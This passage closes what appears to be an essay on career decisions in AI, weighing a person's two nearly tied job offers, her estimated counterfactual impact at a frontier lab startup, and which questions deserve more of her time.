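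Personal fit is also easier to judge than p, and a rough guess at p could make a decision worse than ignoring p would. Ruth's offers, at 60.8 and 62.7, are effectively tied, and the decimal places only make the steps easier to check. She would be foolish to turn down a job she would love because of a two-point difference between two guesses. With scores this close, she has reason to go back to fit and career capital.

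The 0.02% estimate would improve if labs published their staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers, as Cunningham and colleagues want. It would also improve with results from the randomised trials that Whitfill and Wu plan, which would test how well compute can replace people. Ruth still wouldn't know whether this startup has a second-choice candidate, but she can ask.

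She can't use the calculation to determine whether speeding up a frontier lab is good. But it shows that if she is unsure, spending an evening on that question will probably improve her decision more than wondering how much better she is than the runner-up.
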